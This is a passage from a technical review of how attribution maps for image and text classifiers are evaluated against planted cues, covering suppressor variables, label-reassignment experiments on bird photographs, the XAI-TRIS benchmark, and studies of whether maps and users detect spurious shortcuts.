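Suppressors can also make a map's attribution share fall as a network becomes more accurate during training, when it is expected to rise. A network could first learn to use $x_1$ alone, with an accuracy of 84% and a gradient share of 100% on $x_1$. If it then learned to subtract $x_2$, its accuracy would rise to 100% and the share would fall to 50%. A correct map may also change with an edit's visibility, because the network may need to compare a faint dimming with its surroundings more than a strong one. Zhou and colleagues, however, expect a good map to stay the same as long as the network uses the edit.

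### Must an attributed feature predict the label?

Some researchers consider any attribution to a suppressor an error. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, require the features that a method marks as important to belong to the set

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}} = \{\, d : X_d \not\perp Y \,\}$$

which contains every feature $X_d$ that has a statistical association with the label $Y$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this requirement the statistical association property. They regard it as necessary for the usual purposes of attribution maps but not sufficient.

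Their main concern is how people interpret the maps. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A model can diagnose more accurately by adjusting the marker for sex. A doctor who sees a high score for sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to a protected attribute, such as race, solely to remove that attribute's influence from another feature.

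Haufe and colleagues question whether a model that cancels a suppressor "uses" it. In the two-input example, a change in the noise alters both $x_1$ and $x_2$ but leaves the output the same. Changing only $x_2$ in the stored data does change the output, and most attribution methods describe this kind of change.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* takes the opposite position: a correct map shows what influences the model's prediction, even if the model relies on something it shouldn't. It defines the importance of a part $S_j$ of the input as the change in output when an experimenter removes that part:

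$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

In the last row of the table above, replacing $x_2$ with zero changes the output from $1$ to $-1$, which reverses the classifier's decision. The importance of $x_2$ is therefore 2, and a map that left it out would be wrong under this definition.

No method can satisfy both the association requirement and one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. The axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and receive different predictions. The input $(-1,-2)$ and the baseline $(-1,0)$ differ only in $x_2$, and their outputs are $1$ and $-1$, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for $x_2$, which the association requirement rules out.

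Haufe and colleagues accept that correctness depends on what the user wants to know. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, including suppressors. A doctor looking for signs of disease needs features associated with the disease. In the opening X-ray example, the developer needs to know both which parts of the image the network uses and whether each part predicts the label.

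The target score for the bird photographs depends on this choice. At $r = 0.5$, the pixels outside the edited region are independent of the new label, so under the association requirement a correct map attributes nothing to them and scores 100%. If a correct map should instead show which pixels the network uses, the target depends on the network, and for the simple dimming detector it is 50%.

### Maps that satisfy the requirement

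Some methods ignore suppressors by using statistics of the training data. The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-input example, the output is $z$, so the scores are

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_1, z) = 1, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_2, z) = 0$$

But Pattern can highlight features that the model ignores. In the earlier example, the X-rays have both a timestamp and a grey border, but the network uses only the timestamp. The border has a weight of zero but varies with the output, so Pattern gives it a high score. A developer might then remove the border and leave the timestamp, which would not fix the network.

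The requirement also changes abruptly when a suppressor is even slightly associated with the label. Any attribution to $x_2$ is an error if $x_2$ is independent of the label, but any amount is allowed if there is a slight association. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what score would be correct in the second case.

### The linear benchmark

To test methods against the association requirement, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The label determines the brightness of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the label adds blobs in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner is a suppressor because a classifier can use it to estimate the distractor's strength and help remove the distractor from the upper left. Every pixel also contains random noise.

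The benchmark has 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Linear classifiers trained on these datasets were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. Attribution to the right half of an image counted as an error. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a random map.

LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a feature's values and measure the loss in performance. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect score. One of the three, PatternNet, applies the same idea inside a neural network. Some methods, including LRP, gave the upper right corner much more attribution than the lower left, where the signal appears without the distractor.

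These results confirm that the problem also occurs with more than two inputs, but the ranking depends largely on how the benchmark defines the correct pixels. Pattern estimates the same association that defines them, so it should score well. Gradient returns the exact weights of a linear classifier but loses points for the weight on the suppressor. The benchmark therefore shows which methods find label-related pixels, and a low score doesn't mean that a method misdescribes the classifier.

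### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

Clark and colleagues extended the test to non-linear problems. Their grey images of 64 by 64 pixels contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like those in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, a T near the upper left corner means one class and an L near the lower right means the other.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but multiplies the shapes into the background instead of adding them.
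- In the third task, the shapes appear at random positions and rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes. They are both bright or both dark in one class, and one is bright and the other dark in the other class.

Each task has three versions, with independent noise, smoothed noise or ImageNet photographs as the background. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a shape can help estimate the noise underneath the shape and can act as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each version and tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of model. They measured the attribution share and the earth mover's distance, which is based on how far a map's scores would have to move to match the answer key.

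In most cases, the maps were less accurate with smoothed noise than with independent noise. The drop in attribution share was largest for shapes at random positions. PatternNet did well on the linear task but didn't generalise well to most of the others, and no method was best in every case.

The models' accuracy is further evidence that suppressors matter. In the linear task, the simplest model was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed images (a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.03). This makes sense if the model used neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise. But Clark and colleagues adjusted the weight separately for each background in three of the four tasks, so part of the drop in map quality could come from fainter shapes. Only the XOR task used the same weight with both kinds of noise.

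The XOR task also shows a problem with the association requirement. Each pixel in the T or the L is bright in half of the images of each class and dark in the other half, so on its own it is independent of the label. Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out attribution to any pixel, even though the two shapes together determine the class. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that they tied to the label when they built the data.

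Requiring only that a group of features predict the label would readmit suppressors, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together also predict the label better than $x_1$ does alone. The difference is that the label determines how bright the shapes are when the data are generated, but has no effect on $x_2$. A benchmark's designers know this because they wrote the program that generates the data, but nobody has such a record for ordinary photographs.

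### When the original content is also informative

For $r$ above 0.5, both the edit and the bird help predict the label. Zhou and colleagues say that no standard definition fixes the correct attribution here, so they use the Shapley value as a guide. The two players are the edited region $F_M$ and the original content outside it, $F_O$. With $a(F)$ for the accuracy available from the features $F$, the value of the edit is its average contribution over the two possible orders:

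$$v(F_M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(F_M) - a(\varnothing) + a(F_M \cup F_O) - a(F_O)\big]$$

Without any features, the accuracy is 0.5. With the edit, it is the network's full accuracy $p$, whether or not the original content is available. With only the original content, it is at most $r$. Dividing the edit's value by the sum of both values, which is $p - 0.5$, gives the bound

$$\bar v(F_M) \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

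For a perfect classifier, this is $1.5 - r$. At $r = 0.8$, if the original content allows the full 80% accuracy, the contributions are:

| Order | Gain from the edit | Gain from the original content |
|---|---|---|
| Edit first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Original content first | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The edit receives 0.35 of the total gain of 0.5, or 70%. For a network with 95% accuracy, the bound is 67%.

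### What the bound measures

The result depends on how one defines the accuracy available from part of an image. Zhou and colleagues suppose that the network cannot distinguish photographs that agree on $F$. They draw two such photographs and define the accuracy as how often the network's answer for one matches the label of the other. They don't black out the rest of the image because that would produce unfamiliar images.

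Two photographs with the same content in the edited region always have the same label, so $a(F_M) = 1$ for a perfect network. Zhou and colleagues call this result somewhat counter-intuitive and a "mechanical" application of the Shapley calculation, but leave open whether it is reasonable. At $r = 1$, a network could recognise the birds perfectly and ignore the watermark, yet $a(F_M)$ would still be 1 and the watermark would receive half of the credit, whereas a correct map would give it none.

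The definition also implies a stricter bound than the published one. Two photographs with the same original content receive the same new label with probability $r^2 + (1-r)^2$. At $r = 0.8$ this is 0.68, so a perfect network has $a(F_O) \le 0.68$ instead of 0.8, and the edit's value is at least 82%:

| $r$ | Published bound, $1.5 - r$ | Bound implied by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
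| 0.6 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 60% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

More fundamentally, a perfect network's predictions always match the labels, so this calculation gives the same result for every perfect network, however the network computes them. The result describes the dataset, whereas an attribution map describes one network's output for one image.

In the earlier example, the watermark shifts the network's logit by 10 and the species shifts it by 3, and the network is perfectly accurate at every $r$. Measured from a neutral baseline, the watermark's share is 10/13, or 77%. For the same network, this correct result violates the published bound at $r = 0.7$ and satisfies it at $r = 0.8$.

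Summing the absolute values of pixel scores creates another mismatch. If two pixels outside the region score $+8$ and $-8$, their contributions to the logit cancel, but they count as 16 in the attribution share. Even a method that computed exact Shapley values for every pixel could therefore miss the bound.

Zhou and colleagues also consider any decrease in the edit's attribution as $r$ rises to be reasonable. But a correct map doesn't have to show a decrease, because a network may rely entirely on the watermark at every $r$, and the watermark's attribution would then stay at 100%.

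### Expectations that survive

If a network's accuracy is clearly above the ceiling, a correct method must give the edited region some attribution on average over the test photographs. Both sides of the dispute over suppressors can accept this requirement, because the region predicts the label and the network uses it. The requirement is weak, since even a random map meets it.

A tester can fairly expect close to 100% of the attribution to fall inside the region if the network's output barely depends on anything outside it. The tester can check this without attribution maps by keeping the region fixed and replacing everything around it with pixels from other photographs. If the logit hardly changes, a map that puts much of its attribution outside the region is wrong. If the logit changes a lot, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may be using the surroundings or reacting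 to the unnatural seam. This check is most promising for watermarks, which a network can recognise without the surroundings.

A method meant to show what contributes to accuracy should give an unrelated feature no attribution, provided the feature cannot help the network interpret anything else. A white border added at random meets this condition if it covers nothing informative. Clark and colleagues (2026) explain that a translucent watermark across an animal may not, because a network could use the watermark to remove its effect from the animal underneath, even if it appears equally often on cats and dogs. If this happens, a correct method should give watermarks more attribution in networks trained with randomly placed watermarks than in networks trained without them.

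## What the tests found when the edit was the only cue

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random weights. Each network learned to separate two similar bird species, with one randomly chosen edit applied to images in the positive class. The labels were random ($r = 0.5$), so only the edit predicted them. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers computed attribution maps for these using Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP. They expected the edited region's share of attribution to be close to 100%.

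No method came close to that for every edit. GradientSHAP did best on average and LIME did worst. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages and shows how strongly a pixel in the region scored compared with a pixel outside it.

| Method | Edit | Average region size | Attribution share | Mean score inside ÷ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | All five | 40% | 69% | 3.3 |
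| GradientSHAP | Watermark | 31% | 82% | 10 |
| GradientSHAP | Blur | 36% | 47% | 1.6 |
| LIME | All five | 40% | 49% | 1.4 |
| Average of all methods | Watermark | 31% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Average of all methods | Blur | 36% | 45% | 1.5 |

GradientSHAP's lead over the other four methods depends on the edit. If the averages weight the five methods equally, the other four put an average of about 50% of their attribution in the watermark's rectangle, 32 points less than GradientSHAP. For blur, they averaged about 45%, 2 or 3 points behind GradientSHAP. A developer who chose GradientSHAP for its overall average would gain almost nothing if the real cue resembled a blur.

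The watermark results are the strongest evidence against the methods, because a network needs the surrounding pixels less to recognise text than to recognise blur, dimming or a hue shift.

MIT News reported that most methods barely reached a random baseline of 50%, and that some fell below it in some instances. The 50% figure is misleading because the random baseline is the share of the image the region covers, which averaged 40% here.

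Beating a random map is also an easy test, so *Explaining AI-Image Detection* argues that testers should instead compare a method with the best trivial map. For example, a bell-shaped blob fixed at the centre of every photograph, with a standard deviation of 60 pixels, contains no information about the network. If the program dims a central circle with a radius of 80 pixels, the blob still has an attribution share of 67%, compared with 40% for a random map. If the program instead blurs everything outside that circle, the blob gets 33% and a random map 60%. A method that tends to highlight the centre would therefore appear good at detecting dimming and bad at detecting blur.

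### Why the methods fail on particular edits

Zhou and colleagues suggest that all the methods did best on watermarks because a watermark, unlike a blur, resembles an object. Earlier research had found that convolutional layers learn to detect objects without location labels. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the individual methods' formulas point to other possible explanations.

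GradientSHAP did very well on watermarks and very poorly on blur, even though the networks relied on both. This could be because it multiplies a gradient by the difference between a pixel and the same pixel in a baseline image. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the baseline pixels are spread evenly over that range. A white pixel is then 0.5 brighter than the baseline on average, while a mid-grey pixel's differences average to zero. If both pixels have the same constant gradient $g$, the white one scores $0.5g$ and the grey one scores zero. The watermark consists of white letters and black digits, so its pixels get the largest possible average differences. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes extreme values and makes these differences smaller.

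Zhou and colleagues blame LIME's errors on the way it divides the image into patches. If a patch lies half inside the edited region and half outside, LIME gives every pixel in the patch the same score, so half of the patch's attribution counts as an error. This should happen most often with faint edits, because the segmentation program cannot detect their borders.

The way LIME hides a patch may matter just as much. By default, the software Zhou and colleagues used fills a hidden patch with its own average colour. A dimmed patch therefore stays dark when hidden, so the network may still detect the dimming, and LIME would then rate the patch as unimportant. With blur, hiding a sharp patch removes its detail and makes it look more blurred. A tester could check this explanation by replacing hidden patches with pixels from the unedited photograph, which the benchmark keeps.

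Grad-CAM's low resolution prevents it from placing 100% of its positive score inside a small edited region, even when it picks the right cells. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-34 has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the edit is a full-height stripe one cell wide and Grad-CAM gives a positive score to that column of cells alone, enlarging the grid by linear interpolation spreads the score into the neighbouring columns and leaves only 75% inside the stripe. The figure is 87.5% for a stripe two cells wide and 56% for a single-cell square away from the image's edges. The regions in these experiments were mostly large, however, so interpolation can explain only part of the shortfall.

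### Photographs without the edit

Across all methods and edits, the average attribution share was slightly higher for photographs with the edit (59%) than for those without it (56%). MIT News reported that all the methods were better at finding an anomaly than its absence. In *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, a doctoral thesis that presents the same experiments, Zhou (2023) says only that the presence of a watermark is "often" better detected.

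Zhou and colleagues propose that the network searches for the watermark and predicts the negative class by default when it finds nothing. A small example shows why this would cause trouble. Let $m$ measure how closely the best-matching spot in the rectangle resembles a watermark, and let the network predict the positive class when

$$f = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m - 0.5) - 3$$

is above zero. A marked photograph with $m = 1$ gets $f = 2$, and an unmarked one with $m = 0.2$ gets $f = -3$. The unmarked photograph is on the flat part of the ReLU, so the gradient is zero throughout the rectangle, even though adding a watermark would reverse the prediction. In a real network, other pixels would still have small gradients left over from training. The attribution share divides by the total, however small that total is, so these leftovers would determine the result.

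LIME has a similar problem with this network. It can hide an existing watermark, which changes $f$ from 2 to −3, but it can't create one by hiding patches of an unmarked photograph. Zhou and colleagues write that methods that alter the image can more easily "hide" an edit than "construct" one.

GradientSHAP may avoid the problem because of its baselines. Zhou and colleagues used all 200 test photographs, and if these included the edits, about half of the baselines had a watermark. The average of $f$ over the baselines is then −0.5. In expectation, GradientSHAP's scores add up to the difference between the photograph's output and this average:

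| Photograph | Output $f$ | Sum of scores, half of the baselines marked | Sum of scores, no baseline marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| With watermark | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Without watermark | −3 | −2.5 | 0 |

With marked baselines, GradientSHAP has as much to attribute in the unmarked photograph as in the marked one, but it would have nothing to attribute in the unmarked photograph if all the baselines were unmarked. This might be one reason for its good results, and a tester could check by repeating the experiment with only unmarked baselines. A developer with a real classifier could not rely on the same advantage if the unknown cue were rare in the baselines.

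For some edits, the network may detect a pattern in the unedited photographs instead of the edited ones. A blurred photograph lacks fine detail, so a network could respond to detail in the periphery and predict "blurred" when there is none.

### Changes during training

In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues computed attribution maps at intermediate stages of training. They expected the edited region's share of attribution to rise with test accuracy. The share rose most consistently for GradientSHAP on watermarks. For other combinations of method and edit, the rise was slight or the results were too noisy to show a trend. Zhou (2023) concludes that the methods fail to reflect the network's growing reliance on the edit.

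That conclusion requires reliance to increase with accuracy, which need not happen. Suppose a network starts with a logit of 5 for the positive class and adds 1 when a watermark is present. It classifies every photograph as positive and is correct half the time, the same as guessing. The watermark is the only thing that changes its logit, so a correct map would already assign 100% of the attribution to the watermark. If training then lowers the starting logit to −0.5, accuracy rises to 100% but the correct map stays the same.

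A flat line is therefore not always an error, but a method that stays near 50% for the watermark throughout training is wrong at the end, when the network is accurate and must be using the watermark. For such methods, the second experiment adds little to the first.

### Faint and obvious edits

The third experiment tested whether a method finds an obvious edit more easily than a faint one. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 networks for each type of edit, in four groups of five. Within each group, only the edit's visibility varied, so they expected a good method to assign the edit a similar share of the attribution in all five networks.

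As the edits became more visible, GradientSHAP generally gave them more attribution, while the attribution from LIME and Grad-CAM stayed roughly constant. Gradient's results diverged between photographs with the edit and those without it. Zhou (2023) describes the same runs more cautiously, reporting a consistent rise only for GradientSHAP on watermarks. Both accounts use only four groups of networks for each combination of method and edit.

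GradientSHAP's increase is inconvenient for developers, who mainly need help with faint cues. Zhou and colleagues report that the methods could not reliably identify perceptually weak correlations.

LIME's results stayed constant as the edits became easier to see, at least over the five levels tested. If the segmentation program had been missing faint edits, LIME should have improved. For dimming, the hiding colour fits this result better, because a patch stays dark when LIME hides it, whether it was dimmed slightly or strongly. Patches too coarse for the region would also give constant results.

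### When the birds also predict the label

In the fourth experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, which made the species increasingly useful for predicting the label. For each edit and value of $r$, they trained two networks on similar species and two on distinct ones, such as a fish crow and a common tern. All 120 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The researchers expected the edit's attribution share to fall as $r$ rose, and used the Shapley bound of $1.5 - r$ as a guide.

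Only the watermark results showed this pattern. GradientSHAP's share fell clearly with $r$, and Gradient followed the predicted range for photographs with the watermark but not for those without it. For the other edits, the shares hardly changed with $r$. Zhou (2023) finds it concerning that even GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, departs from the prediction. But the bound applies to accuracy, not the network's output, so a correct map can violate it.

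The researchers also expected the edit to get less attribution when the two species were distinct, since a network can then make better use of the birds. At $r = 0.8$, a network using only the birds would reach 80% accuracy if it recognised the species perfectly, but only about 58% if it confused ravens and fish crows as often as the eight-species network did. Yet the attribution shares showed no clear difference between similar and distinct pairs.

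The methods may be insensitive to what the networks use, or the networks may have relied on the edit at every $r$, in which case a flat line would be correct. A tester could distinguish the two by removing the edit from the test photographs and counting how many predictions change. If about as many change at $r = 0.8$ as at $r = 0.5$, there is no reason to expect a lower attribution share. Without that count, the fourth experiment is weaker evidence about the methods than the first.

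### Whether any method can pass

If every method fails a test, the test may be at fault. Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to beer reviews, and the results suggest that a good explanation can pass. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. These articles made up 7.9% of the words.

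Some text networks compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a review. In the tests, the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their share of the words. Rationale models, which first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone, did far better. In all but one configuration, they selected the articles almost perfectly.

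The rationale model's success shows that a method can clearly pass a test that uses label reassignment. But a rationale model has an advantage because its classifier never sees the words the model leaves out, so a method applied to an ordinary image network may not do as well.

The text experiments also show how much results can vary between training runs. In one version, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. The first network put all its attention on those articles. Zhou and colleagues then trained ten more networks in the same way. Across all 11 networks, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every network was more than 97% accurate. Many trends in the bird experiments are based on only four groups or four networks, so some might also change with new training runs.

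### Later uses of the procedure

Few later studies seem to repeat the full procedure on photographs, with reassigned labels, a local edit and an accuracy above the ceiling. The 2023 thesis reports the original experiments again, so it is not an independent replication. The closest later studies plant a cue but change one of the other steps.

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) tests a newer method, DiET, which fine-tunes a classifier so that masking irrelevant pixels does not change its predictions. In one test, the researchers placed a small, barely perceptible patch of noise at a random position in every image of the "normal" class and treated the patch as the correct answer. The patch resembles the faint edits that matter most in practice, but the classifier may not need it if the rest of the image also predicts the label. Because DiET changes the classifier, its maps describe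 the original network only if the fine-tuned one still uses the same cues.

Clark and colleagues planted a watermark in 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs. The watermark alone predicts 80% of the labels, but a good network can do better by recognizing the animals, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the watermark. This design is more realistic than random labels, but low attribution to the watermark is no longer necessarily an error, because the network may not be using it.

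*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) reverses the test by adding a cue only after training. The network has never learned to use the cue, so a good method should ignore it. In an example with simple shapes, the maps from Integrated Gradients, LIME and two other methods shifted towards an added pixel. However, a network can react to a pixel it never saw in training, so a tester would also have to check that the output stayed the same.

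*Explaining AI-Image Detection* looks for regions that a diffusion model has repainted, using programs trained to detect AI-generated images. It reports a negative result for attribution maps but limits the conclusion to this task. It notes that other researchers have found several methods that beat a random baseline in ordinary object classification.

The bird experiments used a convolutional network, but many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others through self-attention. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. The ranking of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored best against objects' bounding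 boxes on most networks but did poorly on transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. Much of their advantage also came from the use of boxes, which are easy to hit. The more exact object masks showed that the maps were less precise than the box scores implied.

These results are a reason not to assume that GradientSHAP would also do best on edited photographs with a transformer. They do not settle the question, because Nishankar and colleagues scored the maps against objects rather than cues that the networks had to use. Label reassignment would work unchanged for a transformer, since the accuracy ceiling applies to any classifier. Training is more likely to be the obstacle, because the original vision transformer needs very large amounts of data and each bird experiment has only 2,000 training photographs. A tester would probably have to start from a pretrained network and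 then confirm that its accuracy exceeds the ceiling.

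## Whether maps reveal a cue the user does not know about

A tester who plants an edit knows where it is and can calculate how much of the attribution falls there. A developer searching for an unknown cue has no region to score, and has to look at maps, notice something odd and work out what it means. A method can therefore do well in the bird experiments and still be of little use to the developer.

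Adebayo and colleagues (2022) describe two ways maps can reveal an unknown cue. The developer may inspect an image that contains the cue, ask for the map of the class the cue indicates, and see the cue stand out. Or the developer may inspect only clean images and notice that their maps look wrong. Suppose a hospital stamps 1% of its X-rays. A developer who inspects 50 randomly chosen maps has about a 40% chance of seeing a stamped X-ray, and needs about 300 maps for a 95% chance.

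*RoentMod* (2025) objects that experts have to review large sets of attribution maps by hand to find a shortcut. Partly for this reason, it introduces a program that edits chest X-rays to expose shortcuts. Averaging the maps over named parts of the picture, as Hinns and Martens did with their zebras, reduces the work. But they themselves added "watermark" to the list of parts, in place of "neck", and a developer who didn't suspect a watermark would have had no reason to add it.

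### Comparing reliant and normal networks

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one class of each dataset, they planted a cue, which was the hospital tag "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the cue ("reliant" below) and which did not ("normal"). They computed maps with Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.

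Their measures use structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. The ideal map puts all the attribution on the cue.

| Measure | Map | Compared with | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Reliant network, marked image | Ideal map | High |
| Cause for concern | Reliant network, clean image | Normal network, clean image | Low |
| False alarm | Normal network, marked image | Reliant network, marked image | Low |
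| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal network, marked image | Ideal map | Low |

The cause-for-concern measure simulates the situation of a developer who sees only clean images. Despite its name, a high value means the developer gets no warning, because the maps of the network that relies on the cue look like those of a normal network.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The known-signal results are averages over five training runs:

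| Method | Tag, hands | Tag, knees | Tag, dogs | Blur, hands | Blur, knees | Blur, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

For stripes on hand X-rays, the same four methods scored 0.78, 0.68, 0.59 and 0.89. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They conclude that the methods can find tags and stripes when the tester knows about them, but largely miss blur.

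The gap between tags and blur may be smaller than it looks. Structural similarity rewards empty areas, so a blank map would score about 0.95 for a tag covering 5% of the image but only about 0.3 for a blurred background covering 70%. The appendix also reports much higher values for blur on hand X-rays (0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92), apparently for the same comparison, without explaining the difference. The stripe results come from the same set of tables. Still, the conclusion about blur is plausible, because Zhou and colleagues also got poor results for blur with the attribution share, which does not reward empty areas.

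The other measures test whether a map would mislead the developer. For tags, the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order, are:

| Method | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 |
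| Guided Backprop | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. But every method except Guided Backprop scored only 0.32 to 0.42, which counts as weak similarity, so the reliant network's maps did differ from the normal network's. The maps of two normal networks trained from different random weights might differ just as much. The study gives no such baseline, so it is unclear from these values whether the differences would alert a developer.

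Comparing the cause-for-concern and false-alarm columns avoids this problem. Adding a tag that only one of two networks uses made their maps more alike in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and image collection, when it should have made them less alike. For Gradient on hand X-rays, for example, similarity rose from 0.37 to 0.51. On the dog photographs, Gradient's maps matched the ideal map better for normal networks (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71). A developer could therefore reject a sound network because its map highlights a tag it does not use. Clark and colleagues attribute such highlighting to the salience of the cue.

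### What participants noticed

Similarity scores don't measure what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious cues. Participants then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use.

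The study compared four conditions. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which estimates how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. A third condition showed the training images with the most influence on the classifier's result for a given image. The control condition showed only predictions. The median ratings were:

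| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, reliant network | Told, normal network | Told, reliant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject a network that relied on the tag. Among informed participants, only those given TCAV rejected such a network. TCAV has an advantage when the user already suspects a cue, because the user can test that cue by name. It offers little help with an unknown cue, since the scores for other concepts did not show that a network relied on the tag.

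The SmoothGrad maps may have conveyed something to uninformed participants, though too little for them to reject the reliant network. These participants gave the reliant network a median rating one point below the normal one, while uninformed participants who saw only predictions gave both the same median rating. Telling participants about possible cues did not change the SmoothGrad medians. In the control group, informed participants gave the normal network a median rating of 3 and the reliant one 4, so the warning alone did not help them recognise the faulty network.

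A participant's recommendation is also an indirect measure of what they noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Someone who noticed the tag could therefore still have given the dog classifier a 3. Asking participants which features the network used would separate noticing the cue from objecting to it.

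The earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues, which used dogs and birds on pasted backgrounds, had a clearer result, but the images may have contributed to it. Sixt and colleagues criticise BAM, which also pastes objects onto scenes, because its images look artificial, which makes people suspect the background.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, ask whether an explanation contains any information about reliance, visible or not. They replace the human observer with a second classifier:

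1. They train 100 networks that rely on a planted cue and 100 that do not.
2. They compute explanations from 70 networks of each kind and train the second classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. They test this classifier on new images with the remaining 30 networks of each kind. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 0.5.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

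$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Real classifiers rarely come close enough to this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

They object that the measures from the radiograph study have no fixed value for a useless method, and that the values for different kinds of explanation are not comparable. To demonstrate this, they made artificial maps for a task with simple shapes and a planted stripe:

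| Artificial maps | Explainer Divergence Score | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.702 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Noise only | 0.512 | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Maps of pure noise score 0.965 on known-signal detection, so a high score is weak evidence that a map reveals the cue. But Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images had a structural similarity close to zero. The results may conflict because the attribution values are very small compared with the constants in the structural similarity formula. The constants would then dominate, and almost any two maps would be rated as similar.

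The ideal maps reach only 0.823 on the new score because the second classifier can do no better than chance on clean images from classes without the stripe. Both kinds of network should produce the same map for those images.

Cardozo and colleagues then tested Integrated Gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole image.

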